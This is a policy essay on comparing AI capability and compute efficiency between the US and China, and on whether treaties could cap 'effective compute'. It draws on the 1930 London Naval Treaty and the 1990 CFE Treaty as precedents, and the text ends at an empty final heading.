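The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) extends the method of combining benchmarks into a single scale, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By December 2025, the leading American scores in Epoch AI's data were 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 152.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The leading Chinese scores were 145.3 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, 145.1 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and 144.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

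Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 8.7 ECI points over Qwen3-Max is roughly equivalent to ten times the compute with the same methods. This estimate relies on an older scale that Ho and colleagues used in 2025, on which ten times the compute added about 0.39. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 apart on that scale and 24.2 points apart on the ECI, so 0.39 corresponds to about 9 ECI points. The slopes from the individual Llama families would put the compute equivalent of Gemini's lead anywhere from 7 to 23 times.

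The compute actually used is much harder to compare. Moonshot and Alibaba have published the active parameters and training tokens of some models, so the standard formula gives their pretraining compute. For American models, the available figures are mostly upper limits and inferences. Willison (2025) published a statement that Anthropic did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10²⁶ FLOP model and that training it had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". At $2 per GPU-hour, $20 million to $50 million would pay for about 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

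| Model | Country | Released | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis for the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | US | July 2024 | 127.7 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Disclosed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | February 2025 | 141.6 | Under 10²⁶, perhaps 1–3 × 10²⁵ | Limit disclosed, range inferred from cost |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 150.0 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Inferred by Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US | November 2025 | 149.9 | Probably under 10²⁶ | Inferred by Nesov |
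| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 145.3 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Pretraining only, from disclosed size and data |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 145.1 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Pretraining only, from disclosed size and data |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 144.6 | At least 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Inferred, since DeepSeek built it on V3 |

These figures can't show which country's methods are more efficient. Opus 4.5 scored about 5 points more than the Chinese models, which is equivalent to three to four times the compute. If its training run used 10²⁵ FLOP, Anthropic's methods were about as efficient as the Chinese ones, but if it used nearly 10²⁶, they were several times less efficient, before adjusting for distillation. The scores are also uncertain, since the interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.5 to 152.5 and a reasoning model's score depends on how long the tester lets it think. Epoch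 AI allowed Opus 4.5 32,000 thinking tokens.

The table predates Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max, and the American frontier has since advanced considerably. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026. A narrower comparison of cybersecurity capability, published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The delay was similar in 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April, and no Chinese model in Epoch AI's data had matched it by early December.

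That lag is small compared with the difference in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Someone who judged the two countries by their largest data centres would expect a much wider gap between their models.

### Large runs that bought less

The errors so far have mostly made a developer look weaker than it was, but counting compute can also make one look stronger. GPT-4.5 used more training compute than GPT-5 but scored 137.2, almost 13 points lower. It beat GPT-4o by about 7 points, as the conversion above would predict from roughly seven times the compute. But o1 beat GPT-4o by more than 12 points, probably with less than 20% more training compute, because OpenAI had taught it to reason. Ranking OpenAI's models by training compute would therefore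 have put GPT-4.5 ahead of both o1 and GPT-5, which were better models.

Llama 3.1 405B used about ten times as much compute as the Chinese models in the table but scored 17 points lower. The Chinese models, however, came out at least a year later and had reasoning training. Grok 3, which also came from a very large training run, scored 138.7 in April 2025. DeepSeek's R1 had scored 139.3 that January, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

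The clearest warning for a state is Falcon-180B, which the United Arab Emirates' government-backed Technology Innovation Institute released in 2023. It was then one of the largest open-weight models, and it scored 111.3 on the ECI. Mistral 7B, from a French startup, scored 111.2 with about one twenty-fifth of the parameters, so it needed about one twenty-fifth of the operations to train on each token. Both scores are uncertain by several points in either direction, but they don't suggest a lead in proportion to Falcon's size.

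## Do efficiency gains help the leading state or the follower?

Efficient methods have helped Chinese developers stay within months of American ones with far less hardware. But American companies can often adopt the same methods, and they have more chips to run them on. Whether an efficiency gain changes the balance between two states depends on who else gets it and on what the two states are competing to do.

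### When the multipliers cancel

The ratio of two states' effective compute is the product of two other ratios:

E_A / E_B = (C_A / C_B) × (m_A / m_B)

C is each state's raw compute and m is its multiplier, measured against the same reference algorithm. If both states use the same methods, m_A equals m_B and the ratio of their multipliers is 1. A state with 10 units of compute then has twice the effective compute of a state with 5, whether their shared multiplier is 3 or 300. Negotiators could then set a ratio of raw compute and ignore the multiplier, including the uncertainty in its published estimates.

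This no longer holds when methods are private. If A invents a technique that doubles its multiplier and keeps it secret, the true ratio becomes 4 to 1, while inspectors still count 2 to 1.

When efficiency gains depend on scale, each state's multiplier depends on how much compute it has. Two states that use identical methods can avoid this problem by using their shared method as the reference algorithm. If their methods differ and improve with scale at different rates, the ratio of their multipliers, m_A / m_B, changes whenever either state adds or removes chips. Negotiators therefore can't settle the number of chips first and work out the multipliers afterwards.

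The regression by Mertens and colleagues allows a rough test of whether American and Chinese multipliers cancel. Its company effects, converted into multipliers relative to small developers, are about 10 for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic, 7 for Alibaba's Qwen and 2 for DeepSeek. By these estimates, OpenAI would be about one and a half times as efficient as Qwen and between four and five times as efficient as DeepSeek. But the 95 percent interval for OpenAI's multiplier runs from about 0.2 to more than 500, and outsiders guessed the training compute of many American models. The data are therefore compatible with anything from equal to very unequal multipliers.

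There is better evidence that at least some methods are private. When METR reviewed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks it knows things that would help its competitors, but outsiders can't tell how large a multiplier they would provide.

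### Why a fixed cap weakens anyway

Efficiency gains shared equally by two states leave the ratio of their effective compute unchanged, but they weaken a fixed cap on training compute. Suppose both states ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and efficiency improves 3× a year in each. After three years, a run of the permitted size can do what would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, so both states can build models that the cap was meant to prevent. To keep the cap as strict as it was, they would have to lower it to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

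If efficiency grows 2.1× a year, as Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, the permitted run would have an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years. At the 6× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated from benchmarks, it would have 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The run's effective compute would grow tenfold in about three years at the slower rate and in 15 months at the faster one.

If the states fear a particular capability that somebody has already reached, the catch-up rate is the better guide. At MIRI's median of 16× a year, a capability that first took 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP could be reached under the cap after about 14 months. That probably overstates the danger if both sides obey the cap, because followers catch up so fast partly by learning from stronger models, and nobody would be training new ones above the limit.

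### Two effects of the same gain

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect from a performance effect. Their model links the money spent on training, i, to the performance of the resulting AI, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts money into operations and depends on hardware prices, while f_a converts operations into performance and depends on algorithms. When either function improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given sum also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders can reach levels no one has reached before (the performance effect).

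Suppose A has ten times as much compute as B, both use the same methods, and efficiency improves 3× a year. Some new capability needs twice A's current effective compute, or 20 times B's. A reaches it in about eight months and B in about 33 months. B's delay is the time its effective compute takes to grow tenfold:

lag = ln(E_A / E_B) / ln g

Here g is the yearly growth factor of B's effective compute. When A has ten times as much effective compute as B, the lag is 25 months if g is 3 and 15 months if g is 6. Faster progress in shared methods therefore shortens the follower's lag without changing the ratio, so a state with a tenth of its rival's compute can still seem close behind.

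Plenty of evidence supports the access effect. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. After DeepSeek-V3's release, Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* estimated that a final training run for a model of GPT-4's level should cost around $3 million. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of both declines.

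The lag behind the frontier is also short. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag depends on the test, though. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those whose questions are secret. This suggests that some developers tune their models to tests they can see.

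These figures measure the distance between countries imperfectly, because the open-weight models include American ones, such as Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka put 177 days behind. The comparisons also cover only released models, and Heim and Huang point out that the leading American companies keep their best capabilities private.

The performance effect is harder to observe because nobody knows what the leaders would have built with older methods. Mertens and colleagues come closest to measuring it. They compared Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, the top scorers on MMLU-Pro at the beginning and end of their data. GPT-4.5 scored 2.5 points higher on a log-odds scale. Better shared methods raised the frontier score by 0.7 points, much less than the 2.9 from extra compute. The companies' own methods added 0.3, and the remaining differences between the two models subtracted 1.3.

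That result leaves out reasoning models and depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. Methods have probably mattered more since then. Radar Digital reports that some of Anthropic's record-setting models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which suggests that a leader can use efficiency gains to build more capable models as well as to save money.

### Why the leader may gain more

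Pilz and colleagues explain why it is unrealistic to assume, as they initially do, that everyone benefits equally from better methods. Large developers can hire more of the best researchers and often discover improvements first. They have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished advances reach competitors only through leaks, employees who change jobs, or independent rediscovery.

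Even a published method can be worth more to the leader. If the method's advantage grows with compute, as the Transformer's did, the state with the largest training runs gets the largest multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues add that a developer with little compute may never notice such a method. It might look mediocre in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse, yet be very valuable in a large one.

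More compute also helps a leader produce its next improvement. Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies typically spend 60 to 80 percent of their compute on running models, and some of that compute generates training data for later models. Pilz and colleagues raise the possibility that a leader's models could do research on algorithms and hardware. The state that can run more copies of a better model would then improve its multiplier faster.

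In direct competition, a small lead may be enough to win. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster trader can take most of the profit. In such a field, a follower that halves the gap may gain very little.

### Why the follower may gain more

Followers don't have to invent most of what they use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 17 innovations in DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek developed only five of them and could read about the other 12 in published papers.

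Diminishing returns may help the follower as well. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from algorithms that improve 2.8× a year and hardware that improves 1.4× a year. The gap between their losses after t years is

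ΔL = A × [(g_a × g_h)^t × C₀]^(−α) − A × [(g_a × g_h × g_i)^t × C₀]^(−α)

C₀ is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start, and g_a, g_h and g_i are the yearly growth factors of algorithms, hardware and the leader's spending. A and α come from a scaling law, with α = 0.155. Both terms shrink towards zero as each developer's loss approaches the minimum that no amount of compute can lower. With these constants, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to 0.09 after ten, when the leader has more than 300,000 times as much effective compute as the follower.

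The same reasoning applies to an agreed ratio. If two states keep their compute at a ratio of 10 to 1 and share methods whose efficiency triples each year, the gap between their losses halves about every four years. With the much lower exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, halving would take almost 13 years. Convergence may be too slow to matter during the life of a treaty.

A shrinking gap in loss doesn't guarantee a shrinking gap in what the models can do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up by Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), proves that the gap must eventually vanish on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a limit, the gap persists unless the measure rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

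The gap between two models can shrink on one measure while it grows on another. Suppose the follower's model gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time and the leader's 99.5 percent. The follower can then complete tasks of about 69 steps half the time, and the leader can complete tasks of about 138 steps at the same rate. If both later cut their error rates to a tenth, the accuracy gap shrinks from half a percentage point to a twentieth of a point. The leader can still complete tasks twice as long, but the difference in length grows from about 70 steps to about 700.

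The relevant measure depends on what a government fears. If it fears a capability that becomes dangerous at a fixed threshold, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, the follower will eventually cross that threshold. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that limits on a rival's compute delay such capabilities but do not prevent them. If the government is concerned with how long a project an AI can manage, or how well it can beat an active opponent, the leader may stay ahead indefinitely because it has more compute.

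The data are mixed on whether followers are closing the gap. *Meek Models* found that cheap models were converging with the best ones on MMLU-Pro. A comparison by model size was inconclusive but suggested that the gap was constant or growing. Gundlach and colleagues also doubt that their model covers reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which change what an AI system learns as well as how well it learns.

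Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has the most favourable figures for the follower. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, and that open models are about 4.4 months behind. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in under a year. But Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, and a follower that learns partly from the leader's models should slow down as it approaches them. Shared progress has kept followers close, but these figures don't show that it will enable them to overtake the leader.

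### Would a cap on compute also slow the gains?

A cap would last longer if it also made better algorithms harder to find. Peter Barnett of MIRI tested whether it would in the 2025 paper *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, the source of the DeepSeek count above. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3. For each one, he used the original paper to total the operations in its experiments and record the speed of the hardware, where the paper gave enough detail.

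Many of the 36 innovations took very little compute to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. Nine innovations took a negligible number of operations, usually because they performed the same calculation more efficiently and nobody had to train a whole model to check the result. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a technique for spreading the memory demands of training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

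Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. Limiting researchers to either the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which already have enough hardware. Sanderson and colleagues likewise infer from DeepSeek V3 that even the most effective hardware controls could not completely stop models from improving.

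Counting innovations is a crude way to measure a cap's effect. Either cap would have allowed the Transformer's invention, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the efficiency gain they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to Transformers. But most of that gain appeared only in large training runs, so a cap could have denied everyone most of the benefit.

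Barnett's totals also omit failed experiments, private research, post-training and most of the later work needed to show that an idea works in a large model. That later work can take far more compute than the original experiments. The six test runs that DeepSeek described for V3 took about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 16,000 times as much as the experiments in the Transformer paper. But researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly, so some of the innovations he counts as impossible might still have happened.

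The compute used to develop innovations has also grown, by a factor of 2.5 a year among those that needed more than a negligible number of operations. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. He thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, even though they would be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

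A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP on individual training runs would still allow experiments ten times the size of the median experiment of 2028. To slow efficiency gains, states would have to limit the total compute that researchers use, which is much more intrusive. Barnett gives the example of an allowance of 10²¹ FLOP a month per researcher. The median innovation of 2028 would use up more than 80 years of that allowance.

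Other researchers expect compute limits to have a larger effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that such limits may substantially slow algorithmic progress by making scale-dependent methods harder to discover and exploit. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* reaches a similar conclusion from a model that assumes, without testing, that spending on compute also produces better algorithms.

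Barnett's evidence is more direct, but it concerns inventing methods and offers little on proving them at scale. A follower with few chips could probably keep inventing and copying good methods for years, but it would have more trouble finding out which ones work in the largest models. A strict enough cap on compute would put the leader in the same position.

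## Could rival states agree on a multiplier?

An agreement on effective compute needs a separate multiplier for each state, because private methods and differences in scale stop the two multipliers from cancelling. No calculation gives figures that both sides would have to accept, so they would have to bargain, and each would have strong reasons to want different figures.

### What each side would argue

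Suppose two states agree that neither may hold more than 100 units of effective compute. The hardware each may keep is the cap divided by its agreed multiplier, so its real effective compute is

E = cap × (m / μ)

Suppose an agreement caps each state's effective compute, which is its raw compute times its multiplier, at 100 units. If State B's true multiplier is 4 but the agreement puts it at 2, B may keep 50 units of raw compute instead of 25. Its effective compute is then 200, twice the cap. If State A persuades everyone that B's multiplier is 8, B may keep only 12.5 units, and its effective compute is 50. Each state therefore gains if the agreement sets its own multiplier too low and its rival's too high.

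Both sides could argue honestly for almost any multiplier, because published estimates vary so widely. An American delegation that wanted a high Chinese multiplier could compare DeepSeek V3 with Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, where V3's multiplier is above 11.5. The Chinese delegation could instead compare V3 with Qwen2.5 72B, which used only 1.6 times as much compute per token. It could also quote DeepSeek's founder, who thought China needed two to four times as much compute to get the same results. To argue for a high American multiplier, it could point out that some of Anthropic's record-setting models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

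The multiplier also depends on the period used to estimate it. METR's task lengths imply an efficiency gain of about 3.5× a year from 2019 to 2025, but roughly 18× a year at the pace since 2023. A delegation could choose whichever period suited it and defend the choice on technical grounds.

Companies currently have an incentive to publicize their efficiency, because it impresses customers and investors. Under a cap, a developer that boasted of training a model with little compute would give the other side evidence against the developer's own government. An agreement might therefore lead companies to publish less about their methods, which would make multipliers even harder to estimate.

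Governments publish measures of AI capacity in raw computing power. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Also in October 2023, China's industry ministry set a target of more than 300 exaFLOPS of national computing power by 2025 (one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second). Neither document adjusts its figure for better algorithms, and neither government appears to have published a multiplier for itself or its rival.

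### The cost of proving it

In the first example of two states with equal effective compute, A had 10 units of compute and a multiplier of 1, while B had 4 units and a multiplier of 2.5. Suppose A doubts B's multiplier, and B proves it by showing A its methods. Once A adopts them, A's effective compute rises to 25 while B's stays at 10, so the two states are no longer equal.

B could protect itself by disclosing its methods only if A first agreed to cut its hardware to 4 units. With shared methods and equal hardware, both would again have an effective compute of 10. But A would have to give up 60 percent of its chips in return for methods it had not yet seen, and trust B not to withhold a better one.

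B might reveal only its results, by showing inspectors how much compute a run used and how well the finished model performed. This would prove that B's multiplier was at least a certain size, but not that B had nothing better, since B could use an older method whenever inspectors were watching. A cap rewards a state for understating its multiplier, so A would need an upper limit on B's figure. Inspectors would have to search through all of B's research to establish one.

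The best evidence of how much developers value such information comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR called this access unprecedented.

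Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could say whether the company had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic withheld most of METR's key evidence to avoid helping competitors. Bot Mutiny reports that the withheld material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which are the closest thing in the assessment to an efficiency multiplier. Anthropic was therefore unwilling to publish even the numbers, let alone the methods behind them.

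Anthropic had held back its best evidence before. When its Claude Mythos Preview model improved unusually fast, the company attributed the identifiable gains to human research, not AI assistance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that its most direct evidence for this was "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive.

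METR and Anthropic were cooperating. Anthropic had given METR access to the company and free use of its models, and nobody was going to take away its chips because of the result. Two rival states would have far more reason to hide things. But Anthropic showed METR evidence that it kept from the public, so a company can evidently share secrets with an evaluator it trusts. Two states might be able to use an inspector they both trusted to report a figure and keep the evidence confidential.

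Even full access did not give METR a precise answer. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the estimate was 1.9 times using only Anthropic's models and 1.4 when other developers' models were included. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) put the share below 50 percent by assuming that Anthropic had also given its researchers more compute.

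A fixed limit would make small differences in such estimates matter much more. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that an unpublished version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

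METR and Anthropic also disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached its own early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold. They disagreed even though both had seen much of the same private data and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

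An inspector for two governments would face further problems. During the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of METR's team, who turned it down. An inspector who later joined a rival laboratory would bring knowledge of the other side's methods, even if the official report had carefully left them out.

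AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about inspection. It suggests that inspectors could work alongside laboratory staff, question them and examine the hardware, as inspectors do at nuclear power plants. That might well expose a large unauthorised training run, but inspectors would have to learn much more to put a number on the quality of a laboratory's methods.

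Researchers who favour cooperation between the United States and China recognise the danger of giving too much away. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cautions that technical cooperation between rivals carries risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, suggests that if direct technical exchanges seem too risky, the two countries could discuss broader approaches to testing. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn goals for governing AI into concrete claims that the other side could check. The size of a training run could be such a claim, but a multiplier is much less suitable because it has no numerical value until the parties agree on a reference algorithm and a test.

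### The naval yardstick

The closest precedent is the attempt by the United States and Britain to compare cruisers, the fast warships a size below battleships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each country's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, but it set no total for cruisers. In 1921, before the conference that produced the treaty, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes asked the Navy's General Board for a "yardstick", a general measure of naval strength, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*.

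The 1927 Geneva naval conference broke down over cruisers. The United States wanted large ones with 8-inch guns, while Britain wanted a greater number of smaller ones with 6-inch guns. With such different ships, equal tonnage would not necessarily have meant equal strength.

On 22 April 1929, at a disarmament commission in Geneva, the American delegate Hugh Gibson proposed that countries compare their navies by "equivalent tonnage", which adjusts a ship's displacement (its weight, measured by the water it pushes aside) for its age and the calibre of its guns. *Naval Tonnage*, a press report, rated the session the commission's most important so far. Two days later, the British Foreign Secretary told Parliament that Gibson's speech was an important statement (Hansard, 1929). But Gibson had offered principles without numbers, and Time magazine reported that he had withheld the "Hoover Formula",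 named after the president.

In a speech reported in *Dawes’ Naval “Yardstick”*, Charles Dawes, the American ambassador in London, said he would expect a joint commission of naval experts to fail to agree on the numbers. He wanted each government to get a formula from its own experts and let politicians settle the differences.

By July, the two governments had agreed on parity and lacked only a way to measure it. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald wrote in a letter that Dawes forwarded to Washington, "We can do little now without the yardstick". The State Department (1929) had proposed measuring it by displacement, guns and age, leaving out armour and speed because it thought these depended on the other factors. It did not expect the result to be "a mathematical nicety".

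Later that month the State Department suggested taking the new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns as the standard. Other cruisers would count for less if they were older or had smaller guns. The standard cruiser had the same role as a reference algorithm, but the two sides would still have to settle the harder question of how large the discounts should be. The department acknowledged in its telegram that this would cause technical difficulties and call for "a spirit of compromise".

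Both sides could at least see what they were arguing about. An American note credited Britain with 24 cruisers of the large type, built or planned, when the real number was 18. The Americans had apparently relied on an out-of-date white paper. Because a government can't easily hide a cruiser, one letter from MacDonald was enough to clear up the mistake.

By September, the disagreement had narrowed to three ships. The United States wanted 21 heavy cruisers, which carried 8-inch guns. Britain suggested replacing three of them with perhaps four light cruisers, or giving the three ships 6-inch guns. The State Department replied that American naval advisers saw no advantage in putting 6-inch guns on a 10,000-ton ship, and thought a light cruiser should weigh about 7,000 tons. The United States would therefore have exchanged 30,000 tons of heavy cruisers for 28,000 tons of light ones, or slightly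 less than one light ton for each heavy ton.

In February 1930, at the London Naval Conference, Secretary of State Henry Stimson proposed a different balance. The United States would be 30,000 tons ahead in heavy cruisers and Britain 42,000 tons ahead in light ones, according to the press report *Naval Conference*. If those two advantages cancelled out, a ton of heavy cruiser was worth 1.4 tons of light cruiser. Stimson also suggested letting each country copy the other's cruiser fleet if it wished.

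### What the London treaty did with it

The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 divided cruisers into two types at a gun calibre of 6.1 inches and gave each country a separate tonnage limit for each type. It contained no general formula for comparing cruisers. The limits in the table come from EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, except for the column showing what the United States could have if it made every exchange the treaty allowed.

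| Cruiser tonnage | United States | United States after all exchanges | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 180,000 | 150,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light | 143,500 | 188,998 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Total | 323,500 | 338,998 | 339,000 | 208,850 |

The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers but expected to complete only 15 by 1935. Article 18 let it build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of the other three. A heavy cruiser weighed 10,000 tons, so the exchange rate was about 1.5 tons of light cruiser for each ton of heavy cruiser.

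The figure of 15,166 probably came from simple arithmetic rather than careful naval analysis. If the United States gave up all three ships, it would need another 45,500 tons of light cruisers to match Britain's total. A third of that is 15,166⅔, and rounding it down leaves the American total two tons short of the British one. The negotiators seem to have decided on equal totals first and then worked out the rate that would produce them.

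The rate also applied to only a small part of the fleet. If the correct rate had been 1 instead of 1.5, the United States would have gained about 15,500 tons too many, less than 5 percent of its total. An error of the same size in a multiplier that applied to all of a state's chips would change its allowance by half.

A country wants its weapons rated low when they count against a cap, but high when it gives them up in an exchange. The rate rose from about 0.9 in the British suggestion to 1.5 in the treaty, which favoured the United States. In return, the Americans accepted a large cut in their plans. According to *Treaty Results*, the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that they had arrived with a programme of 23 heavy cruisers and would complete no more than 15 before 1936.

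Counting tonnage required detailed rules. The treaty text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, defines a ton as 2,240 pounds. It also requires a submarine's displacement to be measured with crew, ammunition and other listed items on board, but without fuel. An agreement on compute would need equally detailed rules, because counts of V3's operations differed by a factor of two.

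Countries then designed ships to exploit the definitions. Naval Gazing (2019), a website on naval history, notes that a light cruiser could still weigh up to 10,000 tons as long as its guns were small enough. The United States built the Brooklyn class, which came close to that weight and carried fifteen 6-inch guns. Japan gave its Mogami class fifteen 6.1-inch guns and replaced them with 8-inch guns at the end of the decade, after the treaty had expired. If an agreement on AI measured efficiency with one test, developers would likewise have a reason to design methods that score poorly on that test but work well on other tasks.

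Hoover (1930), in *Statement About the London Naval Conference*, welcomed the "final abolition of competition in naval arms between the greatest naval powers". Japan resented its smaller allowance and withdrew from the treaty system, and the limits expired at the end of 1936, less than seven years later. They failed more because of the ratio between the countries than because of the exchange rate for cruisers, but an AI agreement would also need to settle a ratio. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place.

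### Counting tanks without grading them

Sixty years after the London treaty, negotiators dealt with differences in quality by ignoring them. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990, gave each alliance the same limits between the Atlantic and the Urals:

| Type of equipment | Limit for each alliance |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 |
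| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 |

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe counted a tracked armoured vehicle as a battle tank if it weighed at least 16.5 tonnes and had a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could rotate through 360 degrees. Every battle tank counted equally toward the treaty's limits, so a Soviet T-55, a design from the 1950s, counted as much as a new American M1.

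The US Army had already developed a quality measure in the 1970s, which rated individual weapons and added up the scores for whole divisions. American analysts used it to compare the two alliances, but a score based on one side's judgement was a poor basis for a treaty. The two sides had also disagreed about simple counts. Earlier talks in Vienna ran from 1973 to 1989 without agreement, partly because NATO's estimate of Warsaw Pact troops was more than 150,000 higher than the Pact's own figure.

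The 1990 limits worked reasonably well for their purpose. The parties destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment by the end of 1995, and inspectors could check the results by counting. Because all tanks counted equally, countries had an incentive to scrap their oldest and keep their best. NATO members also passed newer tanks to allies with older ones, so the average quality of the remaining tanks rose.

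The equivalent for AI would be a limit on chips with no multiplier. It would need a minimum performance to define which chips counted, just as the treaty needed a minimum weight and gun size for tanks. If the agreement counted units instead of computing speed, states would replace old chips with better ones. Either way, they would keep improving their algorithms. Tank designs improved slowly enough for an unweighted count to remain useful for years, but at 3× a year, better algorithms alone would triple what the permitted chips could do in the first year.

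Equal limits would also be harder to accept for compute than they were for tanks. The Warsaw Pact had far more tanks than NATO and agreed to destroy most of the excess when the Soviet Union was in political and economic crisis. AI Frontiers estimates that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much compute as China, so equal limits would require the United States to give up around 90 percent of its compute or let China build up to the same level. Limits based on current holdings would instead be hard for China to accept, because they would keep it in second place.

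### When a crude rate might be enough

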